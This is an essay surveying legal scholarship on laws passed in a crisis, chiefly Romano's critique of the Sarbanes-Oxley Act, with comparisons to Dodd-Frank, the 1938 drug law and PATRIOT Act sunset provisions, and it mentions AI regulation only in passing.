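# Legal scholars' warnings about hasty crisis legislation, and what they imply for AI

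## Why laws made in a crisis are said to go wrong

Crisis legislation is law that a legislature passes during or soon after a shocking event and presents as the answer to it. Two American examples come up most often. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), a law on company accounts, auditors and boards, after accounting frauds came to light at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance, within weeks of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Some legal scholars argue that such laws tend to fail to address the causes of the disaster and then prove very hard to repeal. Most of these scholars were writing about finance, but their argument also matters for artificial intelligence because advocates have already drafted rules that a government could adopt after an AI incident.

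### How an event becomes a law

Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist John Kingdon and his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as streams that mostly run separately. Experts and campaigners work on their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda. If the public mood has also shifted, or an election has changed who holds office, a policy window may open, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or groups who promote a favoured proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem, so in Kingdon's account the proposal is often older than the problem it ends up solving.

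In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale Law School professor Roberta Romano turned Kingdon's description into a criticism. She pointed to the signs of an open window in 2002. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business had dropped from 28% to 20% in a year, share prices were falling, and congressional elections were months away. Her most extreme case of an entrepreneur's opportunism is a campaign finance law, the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. The bill had stalled before Enron fell, and its supporters got it passed afterwards, although nobody alleged that Enron's political donations had anything to do with its collapse.

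The critics' argument rests on three premises:

1. Legislators must act before anyone knows what caused the disaster.
2. They therefore take ready-made proposals, drafted before the crisis, which may not fit it.
3. The resulting law is hard to undo.

All three have to hold. A hasty law that Congress could easily correct would do little lasting harm, and a permanent law that fitted the problem would be no cause for concern. Romano's complaint is that the proposals fit the problem poorly, not that they are old. She grants that Congress rarely builds anything from scratch and that successful reforms usually recombine ideas that have circulated for years.

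This can happen even when legislators are calm and sensible. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano 2024) argues that a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected will rationally conclude that voters expect a new law, even when no one can yet say which law would help. Once the law has passed, the obstacles that make American legislation slow (two chambers, their committees, a possible veto) also protect it from repeal. Floor time is scarce, so Congress moves on to other business. Firms that have paid to comply may come to like the rules. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said in 2015 that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat" around the bank's business, because new competitors struggle to get in. Regulators tend to leave existing rules alone once the public has lost interest.

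Romano's "iron law of financial regulation" is that financial crises always bring laws that increase regulation and are hard to revise. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* she describes the long-run result as a one-way ratchet, in which rules grow with each crisis and do not shrink afterwards. In her view, finance makes the problem worse because new products keep appearing and firms adapt to the rules, so even a rule that fitted when it passed may stop fitting.

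### Crashes, bubbles and cascades

The legal historian Stuart Banner noticed the timing before Romano did. His 1997 paper, *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, reviews three hundred years of English and American rules on trading shares and government debt. All eighteenth-century English regulation of this trading, enacted or proposed, came straight after sustained price falls. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after that year's crash, and the federal securities acts followed the crash of 1929.

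Banner argues that hostility to speculators is always present, but while prices rise, too many people are making money for it to become law. When prices fall, opposition to such laws fades. Ignorance plays little part in this explanation. He called the pattern a general trend, not an absolute rule. Romano herself noted in 2005 that the stock market crash of October 1987 was a large exception because it brought no major law. Market crashes therefore don't always lead to major laws, even if banking crises do.

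Larry Ribstein's *Bubble Laws* (2003) gave the critics one of their catchphrases for the flawed statutes that follow the bursting of a market bubble. The accounting scholar Luzi Hail provides broader evidence on timing in *Corporate scandals and regulation*, which draws on a record of more than 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over two centuries. Scandals tended to precede regulation, as the critics would expect, but they also tended to follow it. Hail takes this as a reason to doubt that the reforms work, and it may be, though new rules also create new offences for investigators and journalists to find.

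Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, proposed a mechanism by which a whole country can come to misjudge a danger. It starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Two social processes then amplify the error. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which makes the belief look more widely held. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the belief keep quiet or pretend to agree, because others would disapprove of dissent. Each alarmed statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, which makes the next alarmed statement more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, and they call the activists, officials or companies that try to start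 one availability entrepreneurs.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for a dollar. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in 1978 local newspaper stories alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who went door to door, led the homeowners' association and kept Love Canal in the national news. The state health commissioner declared an emergency. A government study then reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Reviewers later discredited the study, and a panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health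 effects. But by then anyone who questioned the danger risked being called an accessory to a cover-up, and the panel's verdict made almost no difference.

In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein concluded from the evidence available in 1999 that nobody had shown Love Canal to be a significant health risk, and that spending the same money on improving diets, promoting exercise or reducing smoking would have saved far more lives.

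Love Canal fits parts of the critics' story very well. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, so Congress had a nearly ready-made proposal. But Superfund's failure was different from the kind Romano describes, because the law did address abandoned waste dumps, the problem that had alarmed the public. If Kuran and Sunstein are right, the public's fear was out of proportion to the risk. Experiments reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) are consistent with this. When the researchers vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people offered to pay about the same amount to remove it even when the risk varied tenfold.

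Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns of this sort often overcome public apathy about problems that have gone unaddressed for years, so they do not treat cascades as always harmful. The same process can produce a good law or a bad one, and one cannot tell which from the speed of the public reaction.

### Counting words in banking laws

The iron law long rested on case histories, but in 2024 Romano tested part of it quantitatively. She took a list of important banking laws compiled by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, and kept the 25 that dealt specifically with banking regulation, passed between 1927 and 2010. This excluded SOX, which covers businesses of all kinds. She classed ten of the 25 as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during, or within two years after, one of three banking crises: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings-and-loan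 crisis (1984–91), in which over 2,000 institutions failed, and the global financial crisis (2007–10).

Then she counted words. "Shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" served as a measure of how many constraints a law imposes. Conditional words such as "if", "except" and "unless" served as a measure of complexity, an idea borrowed from software engineering: each condition in a program creates a fork, and the more forks there are, the harder it is to work out what will happen. A separate index, running up to 1, captured how much authority Congress handed to agencies after allowing for the limits it set on them. These are Romano's averages:

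| Average per law | Crisis-driven | Other | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 | 0.035 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 | 0.046 |
| Delegation to agencies | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The gaps in wording are large, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker. The p-values for the two word counts come from one-sided tests, and both would exceed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Romano's regressions, which allow for changes in drafting over time, give stronger support. In them, a crisis-driven law contains about 860 more restrictive words than one from a calmer year. But there are only ten crisis-driven laws, and the counts are raw totals, so one very long law can raise the average a lot. An example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the global financial crisis.

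Critics say that legislators in a crisis act without understanding the problem. If members of Congress knew how little they understood, they could leave the hard choices to agencies, which would write the detailed rules later with better information. Romano found no significant difference in average delegation between crisis-driven laws and others, which counts somewhat against the idea that Congress delegates to make up for what it doesn't know. But the delegation index covered only 20 laws, and the crisis-driven ones scored nearly twice as high, so the result doesn't establish that there is no difference.

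Romano also counted restrictive words in the banking regulations that agencies issued afterwards. In the year after a crisis-driven law, the number of these words grew by 17% on average, against 3% after other laws. This result is fragile, because the difference in averages was no longer significant when she compared absolute increases instead of growth rates, and she says she cannot fully explain why. The savings-and-loan crisis also doesn't fit the pattern well. It produced six of the ten crisis-driven laws, yet restrictive words grew at only 2.4% a year over that period, compared with 12% in the Depression and 11% around the global financial crisis. Romano suggests that the damage was more regional, or that divided government held regulators back, but finds neither explanation entirely satisfactory.

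A count of this kind can show that one law contains more commands and more branching than another, but not that the commands are strict, that regulators enforce them, or that they miss the cause of the crisis. A short law can grant sweeping powers, and a long one can mainly cut rules back. Romano accepts these limits. She also concedes that the iron law does not make more regulation bad policy, because financial crises do damage for years, and rules that make them rarer or milder are worth having if the benefits exceed the costs. She wants a routine for reviewing crisis laws once the panic is over.

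### Where the critics meet resistance

In *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”* (2024), Berkeley economist Francesco Trebbi found the evidence encouraging but well short of an iron law. Trebbi objected that three banking crises are too few. If one includes currency and inflation crises, the United States had 12 episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering 32 of 102 years. With a crisis under way in nearly a third of those years, it is hard to say which event a law responded to.

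Trebbi also had evidence that word counts go wrong in practice. He compared a text-based measure with one that he and his colleagues had built from compliance costs, looking at oil and gas extraction, which the Energy Policy Act of 2005 deregulated. The text-based measure failed to tell deregulation from regulation, though it did better on hospitals after the Affordable Care Act of 2010. A researcher who relies on it alone can therefore get the direction of change wrong.

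Trebbi's most damaging point is that a long, complicated law may be the right response to a crisis that exposes several weaknesses at once. The extra words would then reflect what people learned from the crisis, rather than the haste Romano sees in them. To prove that a provision fits poorly, someone would have to work out what a suitable one would have been, and Romano's test does not attempt this. The numbers therefore provide almost no evidence about whether laws made in a crisis fit poorly.

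John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform laws follow crashes and often contain flaws, but he draws the opposite lesson. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is smaller, well funded and always present when laws are made, so in ordinary times the industry wins. A crisis changes this for a while because it gives political entrepreneurs a reason to take on the work of organising everyone else. Coffee would say that waiting for calm means waiting until the industry is back in charge, so the realistic alternative to a hasty law may be no law.

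He also disputes the ratchet. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which regulation tightens with the crisis law and then loosens through half-hearted implementation, weak enforcement and eventual repeal of some provisions. The loosening usually removes the law's mistakes, along with much that was useful. Coffee (2018) reported that American policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, and that Congress had rolled back the stress tests for banks, which he thought perhaps the most useful part of Dodd-Frank. Erik Gerding's *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation*, a 2013 history of financial crises over three centuries, supports the falling half of the curve, finding that regulation weakens during booms, just as the danger builds.

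Romano replies that her data show no such wave. The number of restrictive words in American banking regulations rose for a century with a few short dips. The largest dip was in the late 1990s, and within three years of its low point the total had passed its previous peak. This is a good answer about how much regulation is on the books, but a weaker one to Coffee, who complains largely about rules that agencies write timidly and then barely enforce. Both could be right. A rulebook can get longer every decade while its most important protections weaken, which would be a worse outcome than either of them describes.

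It is also unclear whether panic drives these laws at all. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge (2022) used citations to rank laws by importance, much as a search engine ranks pages, and checked how many of the important ones followed crises. The link was strong for securities laws and far weaker for banking laws. Romano thinks their list of laws is unsuitable for testing her claim, which is only that Congress always responds to a financial crisis. Yet 15 of the 25 banking laws on her own list fall outside the crisis periods. Close elections, a giant bank merger and a pandemic have all prompted major financial legislation.

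A policy entrepreneur's draft also usually changes before it becomes law. Sponsors give up provisions to win votes, opponents add their own, and the coalition behind the bill may be quite different by the end. Crisis laws vary in how much they take from proposals written beforehand, and in how badly those proposals fit the crisis.

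## Whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act fitted the scandals behind it

Romano built her argument on SOX, so the law is the natural test of the claim that ready-made proposals miss the problem. It passed nearly eight months after the first House committee hearing on Enron, and it was stalled for much of that time.

### From Enron to July 2002

Enron admitted in the autumn of 2001 that its published accounts were wrong, and it soon went bankrupt. The Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002 by 334 votes to 90, after one day of debate. Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote, and Paul Sarbanes, who chaired its Banking Committee, wanted a tougher bill. Republicans on the committee proposed more than a hundred amendments to his draft. Sarbanes needed until the end of May to satisfy his own party and another month to win over Michael Enzi, the Senate's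 only certified public accountant. In return, Enzi got a provision that let up to two accountants sit on the board of a new audit regulator. Even then, the Senate majority leader hoped only for a vote after the August recess.

WorldCom's fraud became public on 26 June. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July and passed it a week later. Republican senators had agreed to cut the debate short partly because they expected to soften the text in conference, where the two chambers reconcile their versions. But WorldCom then filed for bankruptcy, and the main American share index hit a low more than a third below its level a year earlier. The Republicans gave in, Congress adopted the Senate text almost unchanged, and President Bush signed it on 30 July. Between January and July, the main television networks' evening news carried 471 stories about corporate scandals, up from 52 in the same months of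 2001.

In a speech reported in Institutional Investor's *Sarbanes Sox It to Critics of His Act*, Sarbanes called the charge of haste "an affront to the hard work and the common sense" of Congress. He has a point about the committee stage, since his committee held ten hearings. Phil Gramm, its senior Republican and an opponent of the bill, said that no one could object to them.

Congress discussed the parts of the law that Romano attacks much less. Of the 53 senators who discussed the bill's contents on the Senate floor, she counted 23 who mentioned criminal penalties and 21 who mentioned the new audit regulator, but only eight who mentioned the independence of audit committees and six who mentioned loans to executives. In the House debate in April, nobody raised either of the last two subjects.

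Romano criticized four rules about how companies govern themselves, a matter American law had mostly left to the states. Several of the rules came from former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets.

| Provision | Where it came from | Older than Enron's collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committees made up entirely of independent directors | Former SEC officials; stock exchanges had required this since 1999, with exceptions | Yes |
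| Ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit | Arthur Levitt, SEC chairman until early 2001 | Yes |
| Certification of accounts by top executives | Levitt's former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, citing foreign practice; then a plan Bush announced in March 2002 | Partly |
| Ban on company loans to executives | An amendment on the Senate floor in July 2002 | No |

Levitt is a textbook policy entrepreneur. As SEC chairman, he wanted to stop auditors from selling consulting and similar services to their audit clients, but the accounting profession and its allies in Congress resisted. In November 2000 he settled for a partial ban and a rule that companies disclose the fees. After Enron, Democrats in both chambers asked Levitt and Turner for advice. SOX banned two services that the SEC had failed to prohibit in 2000, the design of clients' financial information systems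 and the outsourcing of internal audits. Some senators who had opposed Levitt two years earlier voted for his proposal.

### The evidence on the four provisions

An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. SOX requires every member to be independent, which rules out anyone who takes consulting fees from the company or has other ties to it. The reasoning is that a director paid only a fee for serving gains nothing from inflated profits, whereas a manager with a bonus might. Of the 16 studies of such committees that Romano collected, ten found that full independence brought no improvement, one gave inconsistent results, and five were favourable. She judged three of the favourable studies unreliable because their methods were flawed.

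This tally makes the law look worse than it should, because four of the ten unfavourable studies measured outcomes such as profits and share values, while the rule was meant to keep the accounts honest. Romano's *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), a condensed version of the article, counts twelve studies on misconduct. Of these, six are unfavourable, five favourable and one mixed, or six to two with one mixed if her three exclusions are right. That is still a poor basis for a mandate, but it is much closer than ten out of sixteen. The results can also depend on the statistical model. One of the two favourable studies left after her exclusions had reported the opposite finding as a working paper, before its authors changed the model.

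A few of the studies found that having someone on the audit committee who understood finance helped more than making the committee completely independent. SOX requires companies only to disclose whether they have such a person. Independence was also an odd remedy for Enron, whose board was already 86% independent according to the Cato Institute's *Sarbanes-Oxley Tax*, an opinion piece hostile to the law.

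The case against the ban on non-audit services is stronger. Supporters of the ban reasoned that an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract will hesitate to upset the client. To test this, researchers compared the fees with signs of a weak audit, such as accounts that the company later had to correct, or an auditor's failure to warn that a client might go under. Romano's 25 studies break down like this:

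- Fifteen found no connection between the fees and the quality of the audit.
- Three found that audits were better where the auditor sold other services.
- One found no connection for the five biggest accounting firms, which audited nearly all large public companies.
- Five found worse audits, and one more did so in only one version of its model.

When other researchers refined the method of the best-known unfavourable study, by Richard Frankel and colleagues, they did not find the same result. An expert panel set up at Levitt's own request had also looked closely at 126 audits. In 37 of them the auditor sold the client a service other than tax work, and the panel found no case in which this had damaged the audit and about a quarter in which it had helped. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando also concluded against the ban in later work.

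These studies compare ordinary companies, but the ban was meant to prevent rare disasters. Consulting fees might make no difference to the audit of a typical company and still corrupt the audit of one very large client. The studies can't rule this out, though they give no reason to believe it.

Congress is also harder to blame for ignoring the research than Romano suggests. American companies had begun to disclose the relevant fees only in 2001, and 19 of the 25 studies are dated 2002 or later, though several had circulated as drafts. Romano concedes that much of the work came too late, but argues that enough existed to make a careful legislator pause. Congress didn't look for it. Only five of the 63 witnesses at the hearings mentioned any data on the question, and Frankel's was the only study that any member of Congress cited.

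The Act also banned companies from lending to their executives. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and two other companies hit by scandal, Tyco and Adelphia, had borrowed large sums from their employers, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. A former SEC chairman, Richard Breeden, suggested that companies should disclose such loans and let shareholders vote on the large ones. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about the idea, and only one wanted an outright ban, so his bill required disclosure. On 9 July, Bush called on companies to stop lending to their officers. Three days later, the Senate replaced the disclosure requirement with a ban, without debate or a recorded vote.

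Romano calls the ban on loans to managers "self-evidently a public policy error", because loans can help managers buy shares and so tie their interests to those of shareholders. Her evidence is one study of 70 firms, in which a loan large enough to buy 100 shares raised the manager's holding by about eight shares. The study did not test whether a cheaper method would have worked as well. This is too little evidence to show that the loans were good for shareholders. Her better argument is that requiring disclosure would have exposed abusive loans while still allowing harmless ones, such as help with moving house.

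The fourth provision requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its reports are accurate and to take responsibility for the controls behind them. The idea is that people are more careful when they have to sign. Romano found two studies of an SEC order that had imposed a similar duty on the largest firms just before SOX. One covered 902 companies and found no share price reaction, though only 22 of them had failed to certify on time. The other covered 42 bank holding companies and found that shares rose when a company certified early. As Romano acknowledges, neither study shows whether certification deters fraud.

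The four histories only partly support the second premise. Romano asks whether the provisions work, and explicitly does not analyse the gap between them and the causes of Enron's failure. A rule can be aimed at the right problem and still fail. The loan ban responded to something that had happened in the scandals, but it was the least ready-made of the four provisions and the one she condemns most flatly. The text Sarbanes had prepared was better by her standards, and changing it at the last minute did the damage. Bad crisis law can therefore come from improvisation as well as from policy entrepreneurs with old drafts.

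### Costs, and the parts of SOX that Romano left alone

Much of the anger about SOX concerned Section 404, which is outside the main list of four provisions. It requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud in its accounts, and requires the outside auditor to check that assessment. Romano discusses it alongside certification, and her best-known cost figures come from a survey about it. Companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on consultants, software and extra audit fees, compared with $222,200 for companies with revenue below $25 million.

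For companies exactly at the two thresholds, those sums come to about 0.06% of revenue for the larger firm and 0.9% for the smaller, a burden roughly fifteen times heavier. But only ten small firms answered the survey, 3% of those asked, and Romano warns readers to treat the results with considerable caution. It is also unclear how much of the spending was a one-off setup cost.

These figures are weak evidence about the rules on audit committees, consulting services or loans. Even *The Sarbanes–Oxley Act* (John and Marano, 2007), which treats the law as an object lesson in congressional overreaction, attributes most of its costs to section 404. The rules on boards also had a cost. Between 2001 and 2004, small firms' spending on outside directors rose from $7.25 to $9.76 per $1,000 of sales, while large firms' spending rose by only 20 cents.

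Romano also set aside the new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which her critics consider the central part of the law. Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, points out that the statute's full name begins with "Public Company Accounting Reform", and that by general agreement company audits had been getting worse. He considers the regulator the most important and most promising part of SOX and expects the law to bring net benefits in the long run. If he is right, Congress found a suitable response to a wave of false accounts and attached some weaker measures to it. The floor debates are consistent with this reading, since the regulator was the subject most House members chose to discuss.

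Other replies addressed the charge of quackery itself. In *Criticizing the Critics*, the University of Denver law professor Brown (2006) accepts that Congress rushed and that the drafting was uneven. But he thinks that corporate governance appears to have improved, and that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions cost more than they were worth. He thinks the attacks were so fierce because SOX contradicted the theory, popular among legal academics, that a corporation is just a web of contracts and is best left to arrange its own affairs. This may explain the tone of the criticism, but it doesn't rebut the 25 studies. In *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, Spence and Prentice (2007) go further and dispute that Congress did substantial harm by legislating in haste.

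The Harvard law professor Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, came closer to Romano on the evidence. He found the research on the expensive reforms, to audits and boards, "fairly inconclusive or negative", while the research on disclosure gave some grounds for optimism. Clark also mentioned a defence that such studies cannot test. Some of those involved thought the law's main purpose was to restore public trust, which he compared to the way a placebo can relieve an illness.

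Later evidence has not settled whether SOX was worthwhile overall. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and the accounting scholar Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers. They found that the direct costs had been substantial and had fallen hardest on small companies, but had declined over time. Surveys of people who work with company accounts suggested that reporting had improved. Research on wider effects, such as whether companies took fewer worthwhile risks, was inconclusive. The effects of SOX are hard to measure partly because it applied to almost every listed company at about the same time, leaving few similar, unaffected companies for comparison.

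Reason's *Sarbanes-Oxley Revisited* reports legal scholar Kate Litvak's finding that share prices fell at foreign firms whose American listings made them subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). This suggests that investors expected the law to cost those firms more than it gave them. Critics also blamed SOX for a shortage of new listings in the United States, but Brown, in *Jonathan Macey and SOX*, replied that the decline had begun before the law passed.

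Romano's criticisms of the governance rules have held up fairly well. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017), University of Michigan researchers concluded that American rules place too much confidence in independent directors and too little emphasis on shareholders. Her doubts about fully independent audit committees and the ban on non-audit services therefore still stand, in the sense that good evidence of benefits is hard to find. She was also right that small firms would bear a disproportionate burden. Her verdict on loans still rests on very little evidence, and the effect of certification on fraud is still unclear. None of this shows that SOX as a whole was a mistake.

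### The same charge against Dodd-Frank

Romano later made a similar complaint about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* she argues that the act did not address some of the main causes of the financial crisis. One was Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that guarantee American mortgages. In many of the boom years they accounted for half of the top-rated securities built from subprime loans, and these holdings caused their collapse in 2008. Another was the run on "shadow banks", firms that borrow and lend much as banks do but outside normal banking regulation.

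Congress required firms that bundle riskier mortgages into securities to keep 5% of them, on the theory that lenders had been careless because they passed all the risk to others. But many had kept a great deal of it, and their losses helped endanger the banks, so Romano thinks the rule could make matters worse. The act also required companies to report on minerals from conflict zones, on payments to foreign governments for oil and gas, and on how the chief executive's pay compares with the median employee's, none of which had anything to do with the crisis. Industry estimates of the cost of the minerals rule alone ranged from $9 billion to $16 billion.

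The disclosure rules are good examples of unrelated proposals added to a crisis bill, although they could still be worthwhile for other reasons. But more time to study the crisis would probably not have changed the decision to leave out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had taken over both companies almost two years before Dodd-Frank passed, so Congress almost certainly knew about them.

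### The drug law of 1938

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is the obvious comparison for SOX, because it too had stalled until a disaster led Congress to pass it. The existing law, from 1906, prohibited adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had helped to write. The bill would have extended federal control to cosmetics and medical devices, authorized legal standards for foods, and prohibited drugs that were dangerous when taken as the label directed. Manufacturers opposed it, and Congress argued over successive versions for more than four years.

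In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

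Congress then added the provision that people now remember the law for. It required a manufacturer to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and allowed sales to begin after a waiting period unless the agency objected. The bill pending since 1933 had not included this requirement, which officials and legislators wrote in response to the deaths. Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of the deaths.

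Most of the 1938 act was therefore an old draft, and much of it, such as the rules on cosmetics, had nothing to do with the poisoned medicine. By the test Romano applies to campaign finance reform after Enron, those parts were opportunism. Yet the section on drug safety fitted the disaster precisely, even though its drafters worked quickly and under public pressure. They had an advantage that Congress lacked in 2002, because chemists had identified the poison within weeks and a simple safety test would clearly have kept the product off the shelves. The section also went no further than the disaster required. Manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, when Congress amended the law after thalidomide caused birth defects.

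## Whether the PATRIOT Act and other crisis laws could be undone

The critics' third premise is that a crisis law stays in force once it has passed. As discussed above, opponents of repeal can block it at many points, and some groups come to profit from the rules. Legislators also fear blame. Members of Congress can expect blame if they vote to repeal a safeguard and another disaster follows, but probably no criticism for leaving a useless one in place. Romano expected this fear to protect SOX, because no politician would want to be seen weakening rules against accounting scandals.

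Her historical example is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banking from investment banking. Congress took more than sixty years to repeal it. But *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) describes that separation loosening gradually before it ended, so the law was less permanent than its repeal date suggests.

The PATRIOT Act is a better test because Congress gave some of its provisions an expiry date and made others permanent. Readers can therefore compare what happened to powers that would end if Congress did nothing with what happened to powers that would continue. The comparison is imperfect because legislators put expiry dates mainly on the powers that worried them.

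### Forty-five days

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a milder bill, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the one the administration wanted, and members voted on it the same day. Several complained that they had not had time to read it. The final version passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin voting against it.

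Some of the PATRIOT Act's powers were older than the emergency. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, in foreign intelligence cases. Criminal investigators had been able to use them since 1986, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). FISA is the 1978 law under which a special court approves surveillance for foreign intelligence. Section 215 let the government ask that court to order the handover of "any tangible thing". Before 2001, intelligence investigators could use FISA to demand records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

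The charge of poor targeting is easiest to check for section 213, which covers delayed-notice search warrants. These let agents search a place without telling the occupant until later, sometimes months later. Some courts had already allowed such searches, and section 213 authorized them by statute for federal crimes in general. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in 2014 that police had turned an exceptional power into an everyday one and rarely used it against terrorists.

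The official figures support the second half of that charge. In the 2013 fiscal year, judges reported 11,129 requests for these warrants or for extensions of the delay, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. Drug cases accounted for 9,401 of them and terrorism for 51, less than half of one percent. Three years later, the office counted 71 terrorism requests out of 15,241.

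Use of delayed-notice warrants also grew. EFF measured the rise from 47 searches between September 2001 and April 2003, which exaggerates it because later totals include extensions and systematic reporting began only in the 2007 fiscal year. Requests for new warrants are a fairer measure. They rose from 6,480 in 2013 to 19,478 in the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*, then fell to 16,987 in the *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges refused 73 of the 2023 requests. Drug cases accounted for 72% of new warrants that year, down from 80% a decade earlier.

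So Congress passed a general police power in response to terrorism, which is opportunism by Romano's standard. The counts can't show whether the searches were justified. A secret search may be a reasonable way to investigate a drug ring, and a judge had to approve each one.

The law professor Orin Kerr thought critics had misread other parts of the act. In *Internet Surveillance Law After the USA PATRIOT Act* (2003), he argued that the act's internet provisions made fairly small changes, some of which protected privacy. His main example was section 216, which extended an older law on recording dialled phone numbers to the internet equivalent, such as the addresses on an email. Critics saw this as a new power to spy on internet users, but Kerr replied that if the older law did not reach the internet, no federal statute stopped the government from collecting this information without a court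 order. Section 216 did require an order. Orders were easy to get, and Kerr thought the standard was too low, but it dated from 1986. His argument about section 216 is convincing, but it doesn't cover section 215, which later caused most of the problems.

Congress took three years to add one power that addressed a known failure from before the attacks, yet investigators apparently didn't need it. In August 2001 the FBI was holding Zacarias Moussaoui, whom its agents suspected of planning an attack with airliners. They wanted to search his laptop, but the bureau concluded that it could not link him to a foreign power or terrorist group, as FISA then required. In 2004, after a national inquiry, Congress removed that requirement for foreigners engaged in international terrorism, in what became known as the "lone wolf" provision. Critics said agents could have searched the laptop lawfully under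 the old rules. The New York Times later reported the view of Julian Sanchez, a surveillance specialist at the Cato Institute, that the FBI had never used the provision, as far as anyone had disclosed.

### What the expiry dates changed

Sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. The sunset clause, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, exempted other sections, including 213 and 216, so the delayed-notice power in section 213 was permanent from the start.

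The first deadline produced a real review. Four congressional committees held more than twenty hearings in 2005, and the two chambers passed very different bills. They needed two short extensions, which Yeh and Doyle, in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)*, date to December 2005 and February 2006. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent and gave sections 206 and 215 until the end of 2009. After that the two sections, together with the lone wolf provision, went through a long series of renewals:

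| Congress acted | New expiry date | Change to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | New limits and court challenges |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | End of bulk collection |
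| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None |

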